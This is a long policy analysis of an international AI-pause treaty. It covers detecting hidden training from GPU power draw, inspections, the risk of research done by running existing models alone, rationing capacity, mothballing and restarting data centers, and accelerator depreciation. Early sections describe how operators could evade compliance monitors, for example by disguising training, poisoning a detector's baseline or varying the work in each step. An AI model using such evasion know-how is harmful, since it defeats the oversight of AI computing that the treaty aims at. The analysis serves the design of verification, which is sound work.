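Electrical measurements could help find undeclared jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp-on probe to record the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 over 23.4 hours of use. Software trained to recognize permitted work flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods of training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

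That result does not scale easily. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 52,000 an hour at the example site. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector. An operator could also corrupt the detector from the start by training a model while the inspector recorded the permitted work. Adding 18 periods of training to 340 periods of permitted work made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely.

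A meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one designed to detect the rhythm of training in the building's power use. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could escape detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, varying the work this way also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

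Those numbers are encouraging, but nobody has repeated the test at a real data center. Even with the extra computing, the example site could finish a training run at the treaty's limit in one to two and a half hours, so a day of observation might reveal the violation only after the model had been trained.

### Inspectors and Article VII

Article VII of the draft treaty combines most of these methods. It lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips, declared workloads, repeated computations, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The treaty's technical body could also limit the chips' bandwidth, speed or numerical precision. Scher and colleagues cite American meat production as a precedent for constant supervision, because producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspection staff are present.

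The article allows sensitive sites to be treated differently. A military data center might restrict foreign inspectors more and rely more on automated checks. Governments may not sign without this, but it gives inspectors the least physical access to the sites that worry Buterin most, and the automated checks are the least mature part of the system.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues say that, for now, chips would need to be either supervised continuously on site or turned off. If a pause began soon, keeping a few closely supervised clusters on looks feasible, but keeping most of the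 world's serving capacity on would be risky because it would depend on untested equipment.

### What serving alone would save

The savings depend on how much of the computing serves customers. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments, and a smaller part went to the final training of released models. One company's spending two years ago is a weak guide to the industry, and the share spent on serving users may have grown since.

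Customers pay for answers, so an AI company that could only serve existing models would keep nearly all its sales at first, whereas a full shutdown would end them. A company limited to serving models would also have less use for its research machines, which would help its finances only if it could stop paying for them.

The owner of a data center would do worse. If the example site's computing were split as OpenAI's was in 2024, about 1,800 of its 6,300 racks would have been serving customers. The owner would keep receiving about $290 million of every $1 billion in rent it collected before the pause, or $500 million if serving had grown to half of all computing. Owners might find new customers for the idle racks at lower prices, and contracts could keep the original tenants paying for a while.

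### AI research by running existing models

Permitted inference could undermine the pause. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can write code, plan experiments and analyze results without anyone training a new model. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress "through inference alone". When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty, they judged that models as of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to do this.

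The AI companies' own reports make that judgment seem less certain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The reports also describe who does the work, not how much faster the research goes.

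A pause would still slow these agents, because they need computing to test their ideas. But some tests are small. Sixteen H100s take about a week to complete the largest run that the treaty allows without approval. Agents could also prepare a long list of experiments for when the large clusters came back on.

Inspectors could limit permitted clusters to a fixed list of older models and repeat computations to confirm that nothing else was running. Customers would lose access to the newest models, which is part of the benefit that exemptions were supposed to preserve. Another option is to block requests related to AI research, much as companies already screen for attempts to make biological weapons. This would be hard to do well because much of the code in AI research resembles other software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with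 limits on research. Only one group of these involves monitoring declared chips, while others involve searching for secret projects or watching the organizations most likely to break the rules.

### Rationing a tenth or a hundredth

A 90 percent cut applied evenly would leave the example site with 630 racks, and a 99 percent cut would leave 63. If 1,800 racks had been serving customers before, the remaining racks could handle 35 percent of that work in the first case and 3.5 percent in the second, and someone would have to decide who got that capacity.

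Even 63 racks, running at 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator, would produce about 390 billion tokens a day. That is enough for nearly 200 million short answers of 2,000 tokens each, but only 390,000 agent tasks of a million tokens each. A ration measured in tokens would therefore favor brief questions over large-scale automated research, which would use far more of it.

The table gives one possible division. The allocations are illustrative, not estimates of need.

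| Use | Racks after a 99 percent cut | Racks after a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and emergency services | 15 | 40 |
| Defense of computer networks and infrastructure | 15 | 60 |
| Science | 20 | 150 |
| Inspectors' repeated computations | 5 | 30 |
| Commerce | 8 | 350 |

Hospitals come first because delays can injure patients and many of their requests are short. Fifteen racks could handle about 47 million such requests a day. Some hospitals might not need a ration, since the draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

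The case for network defense is also strong, but a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker as well as a defender. A military seeking an exemption would also use the security category. Scientific work such as climate modeling and drug discovery can involve training specialized models, so inspectors would have to approve individual training runs. The draft treaty permits research on such applications if the research does not advance general abilities.

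Commercial use accounts for most of the difference between the two cuts. It would get 350 racks under the smaller cut, about a fifth of the site's earlier serving capacity, and eight racks under the larger one, less than half a percent. Governments could auction the commercial share, so that it went to the buyers willing to pay most and raised money for the owners of idled clusters. They would have to exclude AI developers or limit how much each could buy, because a lab seeking a lead for the end of the pause might outbid everyone else.

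Governments could run one site in full and seal the other 99, instead of leaving 63 racks on at each of a hundred similar sites. Inspectors would then have only one site to watch closely, but that site could complete a banned run in under an hour, whereas 63 racks would need about two and a half days. The host country would also control nearly all the remaining computing.

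## What happens to equipment left off for a year or two?

Most racks at a sealed site would have no permitted work to run, so their owner would have to mothball them, which means preparing them for long disuse and maintaining them so that they can restart. Accelerators kept in dry air should survive a year or two without power. The coolant, batteries and stored data need more care, and technicians could take months to get everything running again.

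### Warm idle and cold idle

An owner could keep the machines powered, cooled and monitored without running any work on them (warm idle). In cold idle, the owner cuts power to the computing equipment and supplies only the power the building needs.

Idle accelerators still draw power, as do the processors, fans and network links around them. If an idle rack draws a fifth of its full load, warm idle at the example site would take about 200 megawatts, including cooling. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost $210 million over two years. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and each change of 10 percentage points would change the bill by about $105 million. Cold idle, at the 5 megawatts assumed earlier, would cost about $5 million over the same period.

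Warm idle also needs more people, because someone has to respond to leaks, failed pumps and alarms at any hour. It might take 150 staff, compared with 60 for a well-kept cold site. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* reports that owners of vacant data centers often kept only a minimal crew of guards and maintenance workers while they looked for a buyer. It adds that today's far larger sites may be harder to restart.

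Warm idle is safer for the equipment than switching it off because the boards stay warm and dry, the drives refresh their data, and staff learn of a failure when it happens. But it is worse for inspectors because a warm site could begin computing within minutes. Secret use would also be harder to detect from the site's electricity meter, since running a hundred racks would raise the power draw by only about 5 percent.

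### Boards and connectors

Moisture is the main threat to unpowered electronics. A film of water on a circuit board lets current leak between conductors, and together with dust or reactive gases it corrodes the contacts. Running machines are warmer than the surrounding air, so water rarely condenses on them. Unpowered machines can get cold overnight, and moisture from damp morning air can then condense on their boards.

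Manufacturers allow a wide range of storage conditions as long as moisture doesn't condense. Dell allows one of its systems to be stored at 5 to 95 percent relative humidity, with a limit on the dew point, the temperature at which water starts to condense. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* allow a current 72-accelerator rack to be stored between −40°C and 70°C if its cooling pipes hold only nitrogen. If the pipes hold deionized water, the minimum rises to 5°C.

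Lenovo specifies a narrower temperature range for another of its liquid-cooled servers when the machine is powered off (5 to 45°C) than when it is in storage (−40 to 60°C). An owner who leaves machines in place should probably follow the powered-off range. Without the heat from working accelerators, the hall might need heaters in winter, as well as dehumidifiers and air filters.

### Cooling loops

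The liquid cooling needs more attention than the chips. The cold plates on the accelerators have very fine channels. In many systems the coolant is PG25, which is about a quarter propylene glycol, mixed with water and chemicals that slow corrosion. Microbes do not multiply in PG25 while the glycol concentration stays in the right range, according to *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a draft by Yaroch and Miller for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

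Plain treated water is riskier. IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements* calls for a bacteria test every quarter and notes that fungi can block cold plates without showing up in the water. Pitting, a form of corrosion that eats small holes in metal, typically makes copper tubes leak after about two years. IBM requires owners to store water loops dry by blowing out the water, drying the pipes with nitrogen and sealing them with the gas under pressure.

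Nitrogen protects against corrosion by keeping out oxygen and moisture. Yaroch and Miller consider it unlikely that anyone can drain a rack completely, so a rack drained and left full of air may fare worse than one left full of coolant. They advise filling newly cleaned pipes with nitrogen if coolant will not be added within 24 hours. Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues, in *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, recommend checking the nitrogen pressure periodically and topping it up during long storage. They also allow storage with coolant inside but note that the coolant can deteriorate over several years.

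These guidelines mostly concern shipping and installation, so applying them to a building left idle for two years is an extrapolation. For a pause of about a year, the simplest plan is probably to leave PG25 in the racks, run the pumps for a few hours each week and have a laboratory test the coolant every quarter. Draining makes more sense for a longer pause, or where the pipes could freeze. If draining took six hours of labor per rack, 200 workers could drain the example site in about 24 working days.

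### Chillers, batteries, generators and transformers

The equipment outside the halls is older technology, and operators of factories and power stations have long experience of preserving it while it is out of use. Technicians protect a chiller's water pipes from frost, check for refrigerant leaks and turn the moving parts occasionally so that the seals don't stick. Before a restart, they warm the compressor oil, usually for about a day.

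Backup batteries deteriorate faster. Lead-acid batteries slowly lose charge and suffer permanent damage if left flat, so they need recharging about every six months. Lithium-ion batteries lose charge more slowly and are best stored partly charged, but a very deep discharge can ruin them too. The easiest solution is to leave the chargers on.

Diesel fuel for the backup generators starts to degrade within a year or so unless operators treat and filter it, and microbes grow where water collects at the bottom of the tank. The generators also need to run under load regularly, typically once a month. An owner could instead empty most of the tanks, since a cold site needs little backup power. That would also remove a source of electricity that inspectors would otherwise have to monitor.

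Transformers hold up better if they stay energized, because the small amount of power they lose as heat keeps moisture out of the insulation. That loss might total about a megawatt for the whole site. If the utility disconnects the transformers, engineers should test the oil or dry the windings before switching them on again. Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that direct the power, needs small heaters to prevent condensation. Staff also need to open and close the breakers occasionally, because their lubricant stiffens.

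### Why solid-state drives are unsafe for long storage

A solid-state drive stores data as tiny electric charges in memory cells. The charges leak away over time, faster when the drive is hot or its cells are worn. The drive refreshes them in the background only while it has power.

A new solid-state drive typically keeps its data for up to five years without power, according to a manufacturer's data sheet, *Data Retention*. The often-quoted figure of three months is a minimum for worn-out drives. It comes from JESD218, a standard from the industry body JEDEC, which requires an enterprise drive to keep its data for three months at 40°C, as a table in VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power* shows. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that this requirement applies to a drive that has already used up all its rated writes.

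Server makers still recommend powering up idle drives periodically. Dell's *PowerEdge* support notice recommends powering up drives that hold user data every two and a half months, for at least three weeks. On that schedule, the drives would be on for more than a fifth of the pause. The notice also advises owners to back up any server that will be off for more than three months. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* recommends two weeks of power after every two months off, and warns that the drives may fail as well as lose data.

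Model weights are easy to protect because even a terabyte of them fits on one magnetic tape, and an owner could keep copies in several buildings. Training data and saved experiments take up far more room. The 504-accelerator cluster described below had about 2 petabytes of shared storage. With the same storage per accelerator, the example site would have about 2 exabytes, enough to fill about 110,000 tapes of 18 terabytes each.

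The owner would do better to copy the valuable data and leave the storage servers on. These servers contain no accelerators, so there is little reason to forbid them during a pause, and they would probably add only a few megawatts to the load. The drives inside the accelerator trays mostly hold software that technicians can reinstall. IBM recommends formatting any drives that will be reused, to help prevent failures at power-up.

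### How often running accelerators fail

Accelerators fail often even when they run in good conditions. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, according to its 2024 report, cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, studied 504 newer Nvidia B200s and counted 17 failures in 55 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Meta engineers, reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 accelerators, and attributes 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware.

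The table converts these counts to annual rates, assuming eight accelerators in each of Meta's servers. The studies use different definitions of failure, and Lablup's sample is small.

| Cluster | Accelerators | Interruptions or failures per 100 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, 2024 | Up to 16,384 | 17 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 10 |
| Lablup | 504 | 22 |

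A job can be interrupted even when no machine is broken. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which operators fixed 22.7 percent of failures by restarting on the same hardware, and a study of 256 accelerators in which restarting this way fixed 73 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one deployment in which software recovered from 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help.

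Repairs are still common. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures required the vendor's help. If that rate applied to trays of four accelerators, the example site would need 2,300 to 5,700 tray repairs a month in normal operation. Network parts are more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a monthly failure rate of 0.057 percent at Alibaba for links between servers and their nearest switches. If each accelerator at the example site had one such link, about 260 links would fail each month.

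Studies differ on how reliable accelerator memory is. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two and a half years of errors on a university system with 1,168 accelerators and found memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the accelerator. In Meta's newer data, memory is the largest single cause of interruptions, at 22.9 percent. The difference may be due to chip generation, since *Leto* cites evidence that H100s have uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because they carry more memory. Tests after a long shutdown should therefore include the memory of every chip.

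A few bad machines cause much of the trouble. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An owner should record which machines were unreliable before the staff who know them leave.

### What idleness prevents and what it causes

Idle equipment avoids the wear that comes from use. Chips in cold idle do not run hot or carry heavy currents, drives use up none of their rated writes, and most pumps and fans stand still. Idling may also protect the cold plates, because Meta's long-term tests found that warmer coolant sped up corrosion around them when certain materials were present, according to Chen in *The Complexities of Shipping Liquid Cooling AI Systems*.

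Storage causes faults such as condensation, clogged cooling channels, dried seals and flat batteries. Switching the machines back on can cause more, because materials in a circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which can crack a weak solder joint, and an aging power supply often fails when switched on. One shutdown and restart should do little harm to sound equipment. Frequent power cycles to refresh drives or test racks would do more harm, so it is better to refresh the drives separately where possible.

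Idling equipment also doesn't fix its existing defects. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training loads can expose hidden defects that factory tests missed. Some of these would appear in the first weeks after a restart, and an owner might wrongly blame the storage.

The failure studies above all describe clusters in use, so their rates cannot show how many machines in a large accelerator cluster would fail during a year in storage without power.

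### The restart in order

A restart begins with the power and cooling equipment outside the data halls. Electricians inspect the transformers, switchgear and batteries, then restore power from the substation inward. Mechanics start the chillers and pumps and send coolant samples to a laboratory. A fault in any of this equipment can delay the rest of the restart, as a leaking pipe delayed one Japanese reactor after its restart.

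Technicians could prepare the racks in the order that Gonzalez and colleagues give for new deliveries. They would look for damage and loose connectors, let the equipment adjust to the room's temperature and humidity, and test the wiring. They would then test the cooling loop for leaks with pressurized gas, flush it, fill it and let out trapped air. The adjustment period matters most for machines that were stored in an unheated space. If condensation is still visible afterward, the *VxRack Node Hardware Installation Guide* calls for waiting another eight hours.

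A cooling loop that passes its leak test can still develop air problems weeks after start-up, because air comes out of coolant most readily at temperatures that the loop may reach only under heavy load. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarizes a May 2026 bulletin on the problem from a technical committee of ASHRAE, the American society that sets much of the industry's cooling guidance. An owner should keep extra cooling technicians on site for the first months after start-up.

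Once the cooling works, staff switch on the racks in batches. They reset clocks and install a year or two of firmware updates. Many security certificates, which machines use to identify one another, would have expired and need renewing. Chips with a remote lock would also need new authorization.

The next stage is burn-in, in which every accelerator runs at full load for several days so that weak parts fail before they can interrupt a large job. Technicians also have to check the results, because a damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues looked for such chips by repeating identical training steps on a server and comparing the results. They traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical faults to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

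After replacing failed parts, engineers test the network with larger and larger jobs, because small tests miss some faults. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers but not with two to four. On the same cluster, training speed fell by 22 percent when engineers went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to retune the software to restore it.

The first large job should be about the same size as those the site ran before the pause. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 accelerators. At the same rate per accelerator, a single job across the whole example site would stop about every four minutes, even after a perfect restart. A conventional job on 100,000 accelerators needs up to ten minutes to recover, so a site-wide one would make almost no progress.

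Published start-up times are for new machines. Nvidia said in 2024 that the AI company xAI began training at its Colossus site in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived, and completed the whole site of 100,000 accelerators in 122 days. The makers' engineers were on hand to help. An idle site already has its racks and cables in place, but its equipment is older and its crew may have left.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

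The table shows estimates for a two-year pause at the example site with the racks left in place. The staffing, labor and failure figures are assumptions. A crew of 200 works eight-hour days at $100 an hour, permanent staff cost $150,000 a year, and an average tray repair costs $62,000, the price of one accelerator. The restart times include 7 to 60 working days for testing the plant and the network.

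| | Warm idle | Cold idle, good care | Cold idle, poor care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff during the pause | 150 | 60 | 20 |
| Restart labor per rack | 2 hours | 12 hours | 40 hours |
| Trays needing repair | 0.5 percent (about 570) | 2 percent (2,300) | 10 percent (11,300) |
| Time to restart the whole site | 3 weeks | 3 months | 10 months |
| Electricity over two years | $210 million | $5 million | $2 million |
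| Staff | $45 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| Draining and restart labor | $1 million | $11 million | $25 million |
| Repairs | $35 million | $140 million | $700 million |
| Total | About $290 million | About $175 million | About $735 million |

Even the worst-case estimate is less than 3 percent of the computing equipment's original cost, and much less than the equipment's likely loss of market value over the same two years. The repair rate affects the estimate most and is the least certain assumption. Each additional 1 percent of trays needing repair would add about $70 million.

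Cold idle with good care costs $115 million less than warm idle but delays the full restart by about ten weeks. If each accelerator earned a dollar an hour, the site would earn that much in 11 days. Many owners would therefore prefer warm idle unless they could start restoring a cold site before the pause ended. Regulators might hesitate to allow an early start, because burn-in means running every accelerator at full load, and inspectors would have to make sure that none of that computing was useful training.

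Equipment could be restarted in stages, with the first racks back at work within weeks. But after a worldwide pause, every owner would be competing for the same technicians at once, which makes the longer estimates more likely.

### Staff, spare parts and makers' support

Keeping the staff may be harder than preserving the machines. A large cluster depends on electricians, cooling technicians and network engineers who know how its parts work together. Diagnosing Lablup's storage bottleneck took five organizations working together. Most of these people would find other work during a two-year pause, and some would leave the industry for good. An owner could pay 100 key employees $200,000 a year to stay, or $40 million over two years. They could maintain the site, keep its records up to date and train new staff before the restart.

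Spare parts would become scarcer as manufacturers moved to newer designs. The owner could buy spares before the shutdown, but 2,300 complete trays would cost about $560 million at the site's average price. It would be cheaper to restart with about 95 percent of the racks and take parts from the rest. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5 to 20 percent more machines than their work requires anyway, to cover for failures. Under Article V of the draft treaty, the owner would need permission to salvage these parts.

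Warranties would keep running during the pause unless governments or manufacturers agreed to suspend them. Lenovo supports some liquid-cooled servers only if the owner maintains the quality of their environment, including the cooling water, throughout the servers' lives. An owner with no humidity logs or coolant tests from the idle period could lose a claim just when many machines were failing. A government that orders a pause could require manufacturers to extend warranties and keep issuing security updates for idle equipment, though it would have less influence over foreign suppliers.

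## How fast do accelerators lose value, and does idling stop it?

Mothballing the example site with good care would cost about $175 million over two years, and the machines would probably lose billions of dollars in value in that time. Idling slows their physical wear, but the owner's accountants would keep writing them down, and newer chips could make them obsolete while they were off.

### Wear, depreciation and obsolescence

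Physical wear limits how long an accelerator can run, but it is seldom the reason an owner retires one. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs at France's Jean Zay supercomputer do intensive work for five to six years and then lighter work for several more. Cold idle prevents most of this wear, although storage can cause other faults.

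Depreciation is an accounting estimate. A company pays for its machines when it buys them but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. Most large buyers use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. Over six years, the example site's $28 billion of computing equipment would depreciate by about $4.7 billion a year.

Obsolescence is the loss of earning power as newer machines do the same work more cheaply. Even a chip in perfect condition may have to rent for less each year, and its economic life ends when the rent no longer covers the cost of running it. As long as engineers elsewhere keep improving chips, an idle accelerator becomes obsolete as quickly as a busy one. The physical life that idling preserves may therefore fall in years when nobody wants to rent the chip.

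### Useful lives and Burry's objection

Company accounts show how long owners expect their machines to be useful. The table relies mainly on the latest annual reports, as summarized in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026). The figures cover servers in general because none of these companies reports accelerators separately.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
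| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Shortened some from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Lengthened most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| Oracle | Six years | Lengthened from five in fiscal 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Lengthened from five in January 2023 |

Amazon shortened its estimate of the useful life of its servers and networking equipment on the same day that Meta lengthened its own. In filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon attributed the change to faster technological development, particularly in AI. The shorter estimate added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025, while Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

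In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argued that such estimates of useful life were too long. He calculated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reported. He thought this would inflate Oracle's profit by as much as 26.9 percent. His estimate assumes that a chip's real economic life is closer to two to three years, according to National Law Review.

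Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen them last. Briefly's *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and CoreWeave's, Michael Intrator, also rejected the idea that chips become obsolete in 18 months, pointing to customer contracts and the value that older chips retain. In November 2026, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. All three men run companies that benefit from long estimates of chip life.

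Burry's argument is weakest where it treats the time between new products as the life of the old ones. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) points out that replacing chips quickly doesn't prove the old ones have lost their value, and argues that the accounting could still be wrong even if an old chip works. The prices people will pay to rent or buy old chips are better evidence.

### Rental and resale prices

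Rents for older chips rose in 2026. By October, renting an H200, introduced in 2024, cost 160 percent more than in January, and renting an H100 cost 35 percent more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. The figures come from the data company Ornn, via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives 143 percent for the H200 and 54 percent for the H100, so the exact increases are uncertain.

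Rents rose unevenly. According to the Russian report, H100 and B200 rents fell early in the year to about 23 percent below their January level, then recovered. The current price also depends on how it is measured. In mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported an implied price of $9.52 an hour for the newer B200 in late November.

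Resale prices cover a longer period. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building AI systems from discarded hardware, collected them from eBay listings. By March 2026, the price of a 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen 84 percent from its 2020 level, to $1,900. The price of a 16-gigabyte V100, which is two years older, had fallen 99.4 percent, to $60. The average annual decline was about 27 percent for the A100 and 48 percent for the V100.

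The A100's price supports the companies' position more than Burry's. A buyer who pays 16 percent of the original price for a model almost six years old must expect it to stay useful for some time. The V100's price suggests the value can nearly disappear soon afterward. The 2026 rents show that strong demand can outweigh obsolescence for a year, but an owner could not count on another shortage after a pause.

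### Does a gigawatt really cost $40 billion?

The loss in dollars also depends on what the machines cost. In June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a 1-gigawatt data center would cost $40.5 billion with Nvidia's previous generation of chips and $47 billion with its new Vera Rubin systems, according to Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026). The first figure almost exactly matches the cost of the example site. Morgan Stanley estimated that a GB300 rack costs about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. That is close to the example site's $4.4 million per rack, which includes the network between racks.

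Epoch AI estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, counting only the power available to the servers. The example site's racks draw 820 megawatts, so at that rate the site would cost about $36 billion.

Bloomberg estimates a much lower cost of about $30 billion for a gigawatt near Abilene, Texas, according to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). That includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers. Huang puts the cost at $50 billion. The example site is therefore a reasonable middle case for equipment already installed, though new sites may cost more.

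### How much rent would a pause cost?

A simple model shows why a pause is so expensive for new machines. Suppose that a machine's rent falls continuously at a rate d, so that after t years it earns e^(−dt) times its starting rent, and that the owner scraps it at age L. Its total rent is then proportional to 1 − e^(−dL), and its rent over the first T years is proportional to 1 − e^(−dT). Idling a new machine for those T years loses this share of its lifetime rent:

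(1 − e^(−dT)) / (1 − e^(−dL))

If d is 0.3, rent falls by about 26 percent a year, close to the average fall in the A100's resale price. If the accelerator has a six-year life, its owner loses 31 percent of lifetime rent in a one-year pause and 54 percent in a two-year pause. Straight-line depreciation would write off only 33 percent of the cost in two years, so the accounts would understate the loss.

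The loss would be larger if Burry is right. If the economic life were three years, a new machine would lose 76 percent of its lifetime rent to a two-year pause. A three-year-old machine with a six-year life would also lose 76 percent of its remaining rent, but this would be only 22 percent of its lifetime rent because it has already earned most of its income.

Discounting and running costs increase the loss from idling a new machine. Investors value early income more than late income, so at a discount rate of 10 percent, a two-year pause eliminates 61 percent of the present value of the rent. Running costs take up a larger share of the rent as a machine ages. If the owner scraps the machine after six years because the rent then barely covers those costs, the two lost years would have produced about 66 percent of its lifetime operating profit, before discounting.

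The dollar loss varies greatly with the starting rent. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of the cost of delays in getting electricity, uses a spot price of $2.40 per GPU-hour. If d is 0.3 and every accelerator would otherwise be rented out, the example site would forgo about $14 billion over two years at that rent, and about $57 billion at the B200's November price.

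Neither figure is a good forecast. At $2.40 an hour, the equipment would earn less than $27 billion in six years, so nobody would have paid $28 billion for it. The B200's price dates from a shortage, and large tenants often pay less under long contracts. Huang, who sells the equipment, claims that a gigawatt can bring in about $40 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that an AI data center could recover its cost in about a year at the on-demand prices of October 2025. An owner who expected that would consider even a one-year pause a very large loss.

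A more cautious estimate assumes that the equipment would have earned back only its cost. A two-year pause with d at 0.3 would then cost the owner about $15 billion. The building and power plant lose less value because they become obsolete more slowly. Microsoft now spreads the cost of its data center buildings over 25 years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Two years is 8 percent of that period, which comes to about $1 billion of the example site's $12 billion.

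### When every owner is idle

The model assumes that rents keep falling while a machine is off. This makes sense if one company or country idles its data centers while others keep theirs running. In a worldwide pause, nobody would gain customers from an idle competitor.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) divides the depreciation of a company's AI capital into physical wear and maintenance, progress at the technological frontier, and the company's distance behind the leader. The paper is mainly about AI models, but the division is useful for accelerators too. A worldwide pause would stop owners from falling behind one another, but the frontier would still advance if companies kept designing and making better chips.

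The latest generation gives a rough idea of how much that progress is worth. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Vera Rubin can earn 39 percent more revenue per gigawatt than the best setup of the previous generation, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. For some work by AI agents, it estimates more than twice the profit. If a new generation arrives every two years and the newest machines always earn the same amount, a 39 percent advantage would make d about 0.16 for older machines, and a doubling would make it about 0.35.

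The table shows the loss for a new machine that the owner would scrap after six years. The last column is again for equipment that would have earned back its $28 billion cost.

| d | Annual fall in rent | Lost in one year | Lost in two years | Two-year loss at the example site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17% | 33% | $9 billion |
| 0.15 | 14% | 23% | 44% | $12 billion |
| 0.3 | 26% | 31% | 54% | $15 billion |
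| 0.5 | 39% | 41% | 67% | $19 billion |

Even the top row may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the owner scraps the machine on the original date. If chip design and production stopped completely, a well-preserved machine could earn the same rents two years late. The owner's only loss would be from the delay, which would reduce the present value of those rents by 18 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent.

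If factories kept making better chips throughout the pause, rents could instead fall sharply when it ended, because two years of new chips would come into use at once. Owners could then do worse than in the bottom row. Customers who had waited two years for computing might push rents up again, but they would probably prefer the newer machines. Owners' losses would therefore depend more on chip production than on how well they looked after their equipment.

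### China's underused data centers

Rents can fall quickly when there is too much capacity, as they did in China in 2024 and 2025. Local governments and companies had rushed to build AI data centers, and at least 150 were reportedly operating by the end of 2024, many with few customers. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan (about $10,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Even if that 58 percent fall took two years, d would be about 0.44.

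Some owners shut their sites entirely because the rent they could get would not cover electricity and maintenance, even though their accelerators were only a year or two old and could have run for years more. Many of the sites were also badly planned or too far from their customers, so falling rents were not the only reason they sat idle.

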